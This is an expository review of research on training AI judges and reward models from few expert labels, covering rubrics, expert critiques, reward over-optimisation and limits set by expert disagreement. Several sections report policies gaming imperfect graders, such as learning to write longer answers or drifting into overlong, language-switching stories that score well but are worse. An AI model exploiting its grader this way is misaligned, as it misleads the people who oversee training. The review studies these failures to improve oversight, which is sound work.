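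But Xie and colleagues took all the figures except their own from an earlier paper. On Arena-Hard, the adjustment lowered the score of every Qwen policy from that paper, including the untrained one, and raised only the score of the new policy. Differences in how the two groups ran the training or the test could explain part of this pattern. The lead on AlpacaEval is too small to settle the matter.

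Labelling this way also takes a lot of computation. The judge reasons in writing before each decision, and its benchmark scores used the majority of ten decisions on RewardBench 2 and of five on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Skywork needs only one pass per answer. The rubric added 6 to 7 points on RewardBench 2 with anywhere from 1 to 30 votes, so repeated voting doesn't explain its benefit. Most of the improvement from voting itself came with the first five votes. The largest reinforcement learning run by Hou and colleagues required about 3 million scores, which at five votes each would mean about 15 million written judgements.

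### Criteria that mislead the judge

Auto-Rubric uses labels to reject criteria that lead to the wrong choice. Without that check, criteria may help a judge only slightly or make it worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter judges write their own criteria for each question without seeing the label. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B improved only from 74.7% to 75.6%, and the weaker Tulu3-8B fell from 55.0% to 52.8%.

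Averaging obscures large gains and losses in accuracy. On 300 hard pairs, criteria GPT-5 rated highly raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61% to 75%, while criteria it rated poorly lowered accuracy to 49%. GPT-5 based its ratings partly on whether the criteria separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the criteria.

Their remedy uses about 5,000 labelled comparisons to train one model to write helpful criteria and another to ignore misleading ones. This raised Qwen3-8B to 78.5%. Criteria from the larger Qwen3-32B did about as well without the extra training, at 78.4%, and raised Tulu3-8B from 55.0% to 70.4%. A stronger model can evidently pass on much of its knowledge through written criteria, which adds to the doubt about how much of Auto-Rubric's gain on small judges came from the labels.

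Like Auto-Rubric, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the criteria that lead to the labelled choice, but it uses them to train both a model that writes rubrics and a judge. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% across ten sets of questions when it wrote and applied its own criteria without training, and 70.1% after training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trains both parts, using reinforcement learning on preference labels. Both methods lose Auto-Rubric's advantage of needing only a few labels.

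### Criteria that change with the answers

Auto-Rubric applies the same five headings to every question. The *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lists how the two answers in each pair differ, then writes new criteria for that pair. The judge follows a fixed guide, called a meta-rubric, to write and weight these criteria.

The researchers started with an expert-written guide and improved it by automated search. In each round, a model proposed 32 edited versions, a judge applied each one to about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and the four most accurate advanced to the next round. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, the search raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7. This suggests that labels can remain useful well beyond the first 70 if the search measures accuracy directly instead of looking for new wording.

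The system's scores are hard to compare with Skywork's because the system's judge can call a pair undecided, while Skywork's reward model always picks a winner. With Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, Jia and colleagues report 92.4% accuracy and 15.1% undecided pairs. These add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure apparently doesn't count undecided pairs as errors.

Jia and colleagues also tested Auto-Rubric with a 235-billion-parameter judge and got 74.3% on JudgeBench, far below the 86.3% that Xie and colleagues report for a judge of that size. In the new test, the judge graded each answer separately instead of comparing the two. That may explain the gap, although the same change lowered the Open Rubric System's score on this benchmark by less than a point.

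A rubric can also become outdated while a policy trains on it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) began with human-written rubrics for 1,500 prompts, with about ten criteria per prompt. During training, a language model compared the policy's current answers with the starting model's and added criteria for differences the rubric had missed.

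Training with fixed rubrics raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the win rate adjusted for length didn't improve (28.2% before and 28.0% after). The policy had apparently learned mainly to write longer answers. With the added criteria, the win rate reached 54.0%, or 31.5% after adjustment for length.

### When the expert disagrees with the judge

On general chat, the labels add little because the judge already agrees with most people. An expert is worth asking when she disagrees with the judge's default. Findeis and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing every label in 65 AlpacaEval comparisons and having GPT-4o write criteria that explained the reversed choices.

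On 65 new pairs, also with reversed labels, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the labels by default and 66% when given the criteria. Reversing all its default answers would have produced 73% agreement, so the criteria achieved most of the improvement that reversal would have. The result was similar with 324 comparisons instead of 65, where agreement rose from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed at chance with the same criteria, so the method also needs a judge that can follow instructions that go against its own tendencies.

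These gains are more than ten times those in the table of judges above, which suggests that labels matter most when the judge would otherwise be wrong. But a complete reversal is easy to describe, since "choose the worse answer" covers nearly all of it. A real expert usually agrees with the judge on most points, and the labels have to show the few on which they disagree.

Findeis and colleagues also tested arbitrary tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. They used 30 comparisons, ten for each of three rules. The model often recovered the rules almost exactly, but each rule was easy to name and applied to a third of the pairs.

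An expert's reasons may be uncommon and hard to guess. Suppose a radiologist prefers one of two reports because it states how uncertain a measurement is, and that report is also shorter. The model may propose "prefer the shorter report", which reproduces her choice and passes Auto-Rubric's check. Testing the rule on her other choices would expose the mistake only if she sometimes preferred the longer report.

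Correct criteria can also be hard to apply. Rezaei and colleagues had people and several language models check answers against human-written criteria, then compared their results. The models' average AUC was 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert questions in science and maths.

One advantage of written criteria over a neural network's weights is that the radiologist can read the rule about short reports and delete it. Jia and colleagues used a similar process to adapt their guide to Chinese chatbot users. They looked for patterns in the judge's errors on a small set of labelled pairs and drafted changes to the guide. Human experts reviewed and approved the changes. The judge's agreement with the users' votes rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

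## Training a model when the expert can judge only a few of its outputs

A judge that does well on a benchmark can still fail when a developer uses it to train a policy. Training produces tens of thousands of new outputs and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, including those that the judge overrates. An expert would notice that these scores are too high, but doesn't have time to read every output.

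In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a cheap grader score every output and asked an expert to critique only a small share. Their successful run with the fewest critiques achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with roughly 7,500 critiques, whereas training on the expert's own scores took about 150,000 scores. The expert was a language model, so these results show how many critiques the method needs, but not whether it works with critiques from a human.

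### A stronger model in the expert's place

In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word stories from a suggested topic. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, acts as the expert, writing a detailed critique of a story before scoring it out of 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the non-expert grader is the same model that the policy started from, given grading instructions.

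Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's marks, which raised the average mark by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They call this gain the performance gap, and they report the gain from each method that uses fewer expert marks as a share of it. Recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

The researchers also trained each policy against the cheap grader, giving the grader no help beyond the expert's grading instructions. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, but only because the expert checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and the researchers kept the last version before the expert's marks fell.

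### Why good agreement is not enough

A policy over-optimises when further training raises the grader's score but lowers real quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established how this rise and fall depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The gain in real quality follows

d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. For any positive α and β, the gain has vanished by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

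A grader can agree with the expert on almost every ordinary example and still lead to flawed outputs being chosen. Suppose one story in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the grader's mark far too high. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a story, so the flaw would barely affect the grader's measured accuracy on pairs. But if someone generates 5,000 stories and keeps the one with the highest mark, there is a 99% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case a flawed story will be kept. Training on the grader's marks has a similar effect, because each overrated story makes the model more likely to write others like it.

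The test examples may also be very different from the policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark's pairs can be misleading.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the improvement of a policy trained against it. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

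One reason is that some errors do no harm. If the grader puts a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's average, training makes neither more likely. Some errors even help. Suppose a policy gives one excellent answer 1% of the time, one mediocre answer 30% of the time and poor answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer is

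(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

The average is −0.44, so the push is 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.014 for the excellent one. With a perfectly accurate grader, the policy first moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. A grader that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would send the policy straight to the excellent one.

A reward model's accuracy is a better guide to its usefulness when it only has to pick the best of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predict success at that task.

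Ye and Benton tried to predict failure from the correlation between the grader's and the expert's marks for outputs to the same prompt. In theory, a positive correlation means that a small training step should raise the expert's mark. Among graders of the same kind, those with a higher correlation usually produced better policies. But the forecasts were far too optimistic, mostly predicting improvement even while the expert's marks were falling. They suggest that incoherent, invented or overlong text can make quality collapse suddenly, which an average over small steps would miss.

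### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The first way to correct the grader is to change its prompt. For stories, the procedure is:

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and marks them.
2. The expert model reads ten of these stories with its own critiques and the cheap grader's, then drafts a rubric that should bring the grader's marks closer to its own. It produces 20 such rubrics.
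3. The researchers test each rubric on 800 stories that the expert has marked. The best three together form the new grader.
4. The policy trains against this grader for 50 steps, and the expert marks 100 of its new outputs. If the average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the procedure returns to step 1. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

Auto-Rubric had only labels to work from, while these rubrics draw on the expert's reasons and the grader's mistakes.

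After four rounds and about 3,000 expert samples, this method had recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, with 50 times fewer samples than direct training. Almost none of the 3,000 samples were used to teach the grader. If all 20 rubrics in a round drew on the same ten critiques, the four rounds used 40 critiques for teaching, just over 1% of the total. The rest were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Choosing takes many samples because a clean measurement of the correlation needs around 1,000.

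Later rounds added little. Ye and Benton suspect that once a policy has trained against a grader, new instructions can no longer do much to correct the grader's judgement.

For research plans, the rubrics recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples, but the grader had recovered 39% without any rubric. The expert's critiques therefore added nothing, and the saving in samples came from using a cheap grader and stopping training in time.

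Showing the grader five complete examples of the expert's work was less effective than giving it a rubric. The correlation could be high at first, but the policy over-optimised sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples worked better and recovered about 35% with around 5,000 samples. In that run, the expert's marks eventually dropped sharply because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages. The same approach did not help with research plans.

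### Training the grader on critiques

The second way is to change the grader's weights. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques, reasoning and marks. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded a new batch of the policy's outputs, the grader trained on that graded batch, and the policy continued training from where it was.

The table converts the reported ratios into approximate numbers of expert samples. For stories, the fine-tuning counts assume three updates after the first batch, which reproduces the paper's ratios. For research plans, the counts assume that direct training took about 100,000 samples, because the paper gives only the order of magnitude.

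| Task and method | Expert samples | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, direct training on the expert's marks | 150,000 | 100% |
| Stories, rubrics | 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Stories, fine-tuning (3,000, then 1,500 per update) | 7,500 | about 80% |
| Stories, fine-tuning (9,000, then 4,500 per update) | 22,500 | about 80% |
| Stories, fine-tuning (20,000, then 10,000 per update) | 50,000 | 100% |
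| Research plans, rubrics | 3,000 | about 35% |
| Research plans, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 100% |

Tripling the samples from 7,500 to 22,500 made no clear difference for stories. Both runs became unstable in later rounds, and Ye and Benton think better training settings might have prevented this. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between rows mean little.

Fine-tuning doesn't work with only a few dozen critiques. Training on a small number of samples made the story grader agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more samples and repeated passes over them. This is plausibly because imitating another model's text at first disrupts the grader's own reasoning. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch.

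Even the run with the fewest critiques takes a person a lot of work. If reading a story and writing a critique takes ten minutes, 3,000 critiques take 500 hours and 7,500 take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. Matching direct training with 50,000 would take more than four years. Writing 7,500 critiques is feasible for a small team of experts but not for one busy specialist.

### Why the critiques have to be fresh

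An extra experiment with the fine-tuned story graders gives the clearest evidence that static tests are inadequate. Ye and Benton used each of the graders from successive rounds to train a new policy from scratch. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained policy. After several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with the expert consistently better than the earlier ones.

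The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. All three would have scored about the same on a test with ordinary stories. The later graders had also seen more critiques, so seeing newer stories may not explain the whole difference, but any benefit from extra critiques of ordinary stories would presumably have shown up in the first test too.

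Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the same kind of loop with comparisons instead of critiques. In each of four rounds, a simulated rater compared answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, evidently because the older comparisons still contained information about mistakes the policy could make again.

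In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting each round from the original policy was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. Ye and Benton likewise found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is why their rubric procedure checks so often. The two studies agree even though their models differed in size, with Wolf and colleagues' policy having only 410 million parameters.

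### Critiques compared with scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's marks, using as many samples as the 50,000-sample run. The policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update to the grader. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again on the stories the policy was then writing, but the agreement soon collapsed.

In the reverse test, the researchers removed the marks and kept the critiques. The grader read the expert's critique of a story and wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to write the remaining assessments without seeing the critiques. With the smallest batches, this closed about 80% of the gap, the same as training on critiques and marks together. An expert who explains what is wrong with a story may therefore not need to mark it as well.

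The first comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critiques, though. The grader that learned only from marks produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, and that difference may explain some of its weakness. A fairer control would let every grader write an assessment and vary only what the expert supplies.

Work with critiques by real people comes closer to this control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why a bare label is weak feedback for a grader that writes critiques. With only two possible verdicts, the grader can guess correctly for a bad reason, and training then reinforces that reason too. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On maths problems, correct answers very rarely came from invalid reasoning. A critique counted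 as flawed if its main points didn't match a human's, so the percentages may include some critiques with valid reasons that the human left out.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained graders on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
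| Imitating 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on 60,000 labels | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on 12,000 labels and critiques | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 labels and 12,000 critiques | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating the critiques worked less well than learning from labels, and it made the smaller model worse than no training at all. But imitation used only a fifth as many comparisons, so the test isn't even. In the fourth row, rewarding the grader for agreeing with 12,000 critiques did about as well as using 60,000 labels without critiques. This result is more encouraging, but the benefit of the critiques is uncertain without a run on 12,000 labels alone.

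EnGRICH uses the critiques to train a helper model. Given a pair of answers, the helper lists the points that a good critique should cover, then compares them with what the grader wrote. If the grader gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Three correct points, one omission and one mistake give a score of 6/9, or 0.67. With two omissions and no mistake, the score would be 0.75. The grader receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is also correct. Because the helper can list points for any pair, it can apply what it learned from 12,000 critiques to the 48,000 comparisons that have none.

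The improvement carried over to training a policy. After 100 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the label-trained grader and to 21.4% with EnGRICH. On a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the label-trained grader but rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH.

The earlier paper *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) also reported efficient learning from text, matching a standard reinforcement learning method on summarising with 20% of the samples. Overall, the evidence favours critiques over bare scores, but only when the training method uses them well.

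### Choosing which outputs the expert reads

Ye and Benton tested whether a better choice of outputs would improve the rubrics or examples in the grader's prompt. They compared random outputs with two selections from a pool of about 100:

- outputs to which the grader gave the most variable marks in ten attempts, relative to the average mark
- outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most

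Neither method of selecting outputs raised the grader's agreement with the expert, either at the start of training or after the policy had changed. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same outputs than between the selection methods' averages. Drafting several rubrics and keeping the best was therefore more useful than searching for informative outputs.

The second selection wouldn't save the expert any work either, because the expert has to grade the whole pool before anyone can see where the disagreements are. Its only possible benefit is fitting the most useful critiques into a short prompt.

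This negative result is narrower than the failure of uncertain pairs in DPO because it concerns only the choice of the five to ten outputs that go into a prompt. Ye and Benton didn't test selection for fine-tuning, where the grader learns from thousands of critiques and careful selection might have more effect.

### What a simulated expert leaves untested

The expert model both supplied the critiques and measured success. If its judgments of stories are unusual, a policy trained to match them will appear to write better. Training directly on the expert's marks has the same problem, so even recovering 100% of the gap doesn't show that human readers would like the stories more.

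There is reason to doubt that a language model can judge in the expert's place. In one test in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a language-model judge rated plots for logic and originality and recognised only 3 of 150 creative ones. Experts also have trouble passing their judgement of research on to models. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between AI safety proposals, and the best model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human.

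A grader may also be able to copy a model's judgments more easily than a person's. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared two language-model judges from different developers with human experts on literature reviews. The two models agreed with each other on every quality they assessed, including those on which they agreed poorly with the experts. The likely cause is a shared preference for polished writing over well-supported claims. If Ye and Benton's grader and expert share such preferences, the grader had less to learn from the expert's critiques than it would from a human's. This concern applies especially to the research plans, where both models came from Anthropic and the grader did fairly well without critiques.

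Human critiques also differ in form. The expert model wrote long, orderly explanations, whereas a person might write two sentences and leave out the main reason. The model also followed the same instructions thousands of times. Its marks for one story varied by 4 to 5 points between attempts, but its standards didn't shift partway through, as a tired person's might. The poor results from imitating human critiques in EnGRICH suggest that the fine-tuning method might need changes to work with human experts.

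A model should work better as the expert on some tasks than on others. *PRBench* (2025) had models and professionals check answers against expert-written criteria. The better models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.60 and 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheap grader for the research plans, reached only 0.54. But deciding whether an answer meets a stated criterion is easier than deciding how good a story is.

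A judge's agreement with the expert can also vary across parts of the same task. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a language-model judge's scores for patent drafts correlated with a patent attorney's at 0.72 overall, but at only 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims. A policy trained against this judge could improve the drawings and descriptions without improving the claims, which determine what the patent protects.

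Testing the final policy with people would take much less work than supplying the critiques. Writers could compare 200 pairs of stories, each with one story from the policy trained on the expert's marks and one from the starting model, without knowing which was which. At ten minutes per pair, this would take about 33 hours, and it would show whether the 39-point gain reflects stories that people prefer.

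## How far experts agree, and what that does to achievable accuracy

Even a perfect model of an expert's preferences would mispredict some of her answers, because she sometimes misreads an option or could have decided either way. This limits accuracy no matter how many questions she answers, and in some fields the limit is low. When AI safety researchers independently scored research proposals, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

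### Ten researchers and 92 pairs

Those scores come from TASTE, the benchmark on which the best model matched researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. The researchers had six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

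The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. It compares only people who hadn't talked to each other, so persuasion can't explain a higher figure.

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
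| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion seems to have helped only when researchers were confident afterwards. The last figure rests on fewer than 20 preferences.

The benchmark uses only preferences of the last kind, but most of its pairs combine proposals for different questions, which gave many more pairs to choose from. One researcher's preference is treated as the correct label for each pair. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

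Human accuracy was hard to estimate because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal scored higher. Leaving out ties, the result matched the label 77% of the time across 85 pairs. They think the true figure is slightly higher, because the two scores may come from people who use the scale differently. The estimate also depends on which pairs the ten-pair limit removed, and other choices gave between 70% and 82%.

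A commenter on Baig and colleagues' forum post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough. The recorded discussions partly support the objection. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one didn't know the earlier work. More time might have prevented many of these. But careful reading wouldn't necessarily settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

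### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose two researchers share a view of which proposals are better, and each independently gives the wrong answer with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.77

This gives e = 0.13. A model that knew their shared view perfectly would match one researcher's labels about 87% of the time. For any agreement rate a, the ceiling is

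(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When experts agree 68% of the time, a model can reach at most 80% accuracy, and when they agree 53% of the time, it can reach at most 62%. A model can therefore score higher than the experts' agreement rate just by making fewer slips than a person.

The ceiling of 87% assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If 54% of the pairs were so clear that nobody got them wrong, and answers to the rest were random, two researchers would still agree 77% of the time. A perfect model would then match only 77% of the labels. But the labels may be more reliable than the scores that Baig and colleagues compared them with, because only the labels had to come from confident researchers. If the labels were wrong on 5% of pairs and the scores on 20%, agreement would again be 77%, and the ceiling would be 95%.

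The formula also counts every disagreement as a mistake. A researcher who disagrees with her colleagues because she cares more about novelty isn't mistaken, and a model of her preferences alone could learn to predict her answers. That model's maximum accuracy depends on how consistently she would give the same answer if asked again.

### Testing can take more answers than teaching

With 92 test pairs, the 95% margin of error for a score near chance is

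1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. If a labeller misjudged one of them, up to ten labels could be wrong at once. On the other 52 pairs, the estimate of human accuracy falls to about 70%.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, so the ranking means very little. The evidence for the top model, Claude Fable 5, is slightly better. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

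Newer models did not do clearly better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. The three GPT-5.6 models, also from July, each scored 48%. Scores below chance can reflect a consistent bias. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 picked the right one in only 31% of 18 pairs, compared with 69% when the questions differed. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

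Baig and colleagues also tried to teach the models by showing them the researchers' scores and comments for 30 other questions. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher usually liked. With so few test pairs, it is hard to tell whether the examples really helped one model and hurt the other.

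Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 pairs, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,500. Finding the radiologist's single weight took only seven error-free answers. In the study with 28 volunteers, each person was tested on 15 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about 24 points per person, so only the average across volunteers is informative.

Wrong labels make testing even harder. If 13% of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as about 7, and detecting it takes nearly twice as many pairs. If people's mistakes are independent, asking three people about every pair and taking the majority would cut the share of wrong labels to about 5%. But detecting the same difference this way would take about twice as many answers as labeling more pairs once each. Repeated labels on a small sample are still useful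 for estimating how often people make mistakes.

### Why some datasets report much higher agreement

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers by more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer is much better to the second is much better. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89. Weighted kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements most.

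Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and they dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but it still makes people look more consistent than they are.

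For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.878, whereas *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389. The second figure is based on preferences inferred from annotators' separate scores for the two answers, which may explain part of the gap. *Diverging Preferences* also reports a kappa of 0.268 on another dataset, in which four people judged each pair. Filtering is reasonable when building training data, but a project with one expert has only one answer to each question, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the noise it will face.

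*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports results for research proposals that are similar to TASTE's. Individual reviewers ordered 83% of pairs the same way as their panel's average. If that average were always right, two reviewers would agree with each other about 72% of the time.

None of these figures measures how often people would repeat their own answers if asked again. In HelpSteer3, each judgement of a pair comes from a different person. TASTE's researchers scored proposals twice but discussed them in between, so a score may have changed because a colleague made a good argument.

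An analyst can measure an expert's self-consistency by repeating some questions after she has forgotten her answers. If she makes the same choice 90% of the time, the formula above implies that she slips about 5% of the time and that a model of her preferences can be at most about 95% accurate. With only 30 repeated questions, though, the 90% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

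### Close pairs and better questions

Experts agree least when the options are close in quality. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each pair of proposals. When they compared a trained model's proposal with one from a model that was only prompted, they were unanimous on 27% to 32% of pairs, depending on the criterion. When they compared the trained model's proposal with one based on a published paper, they were unanimous on 5% to 12%. Three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would be unanimous 11% of the time.

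*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a language-model judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Most of their disagreement was about whether to call a tie.

This is a problem for active learning, because many selection rules pick close pairs, whereas TASTE's filters keep pairs with a clear gap. If an algorithm selects the closest proposals for researchers to compare, their agreement should therefore be nearer 53% than 77%. A simple remedy is to let people decline to choose. Baig and colleagues told their researchers to mark close proposals as roughly equal, because they wanted a few reliable preferences rather than many forced ones.

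Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build reliability into the choice of question. They assume that people also answer unreliably when two options are very different, because there is little common ground for comparing them. Their model places each option in a space and gives the person an ideal point in it. If d_A and d_B are the squared distances from that point to options A and B, the chance of choosing A is

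σ( (d_B − d_A) / (s√(d_A² + d_B²)) )

where σ is the logistic function and s sets the amount of noise.

Suppose someone is choosing a shade of blue, s is 0.5, and the ideal shade is 1 unit from the midpoint between two samples. If each sample is 0.1 units from the midpoint, the person picks the closer match 63% of the time. At 1 unit this rises to 88%, and at 10 units it falls back to 63% because both samples are far from the ideal. A Bradley–Terry model with constant noise would predict a near-certain answer at 10 units, so an algorithm using it would favour samples that are as different as possible.

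The new algorithm centres the pair on its current best estimate of the ideal point, so it can't predict the answer. It separates the options in the direction where its estimate is least certain, then searches for the distance at which the person should be most sure of their answer. If the options come from a fixed set, such as existing text summaries, the algorithm looks for a pair in that set that is nearly as informative as the ideal pair.

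### An expert can be consistent and biased

Asking better questions and repeating questions both reduce slips, but neither reveals a bias. Suppose a radiologist has a habit that leads her to prefer the wrong scan report in 10% of pairs, and she also slips on 5% of her answers, so 14% of her answers are wrong overall. Asking every question three times and taking the majority lowers this to just under 11%, and further repetition can't lower it below 10%. She would still score well on a test of self-consistency, and a model trained on her answers would reproduce the habit.

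Such a bias matters only when her judgement is a proxy for something else, such as which report leads to better treatment. In that case, asking a second expert some of the same questions is more useful than asking her again. If each expert is consistent but they often disagree, either at least one is biased or they want different things, and asking for their reasons may show which.

TASTE depends heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of its 92 labels, and four of the ten supplied none, so a model could gain many points by learning that one person's taste. The other researchers' judgments are a partial check on this. The majority of them agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16.

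Adding more experts doesn't correct a bias that they share. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 26,804 choices between medical answers by more than 700 clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer. Their preferences were a poor guide to safety, which clinicians had also rated directly. The clinicians evidently knew how to judge safety, but their choices of the better answer didn't reflect that knowledge. A separate question about harm might have revealed more than thousands of extra comparisons.

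The only complete check is against results. For research proposals, that could mean running the experiments. Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that measured research judgement by experimental results or by citations. Such a test measures something different from TASTE, because a model can predict experimental results well and still disagree with researchers about which experiments are worth doing.
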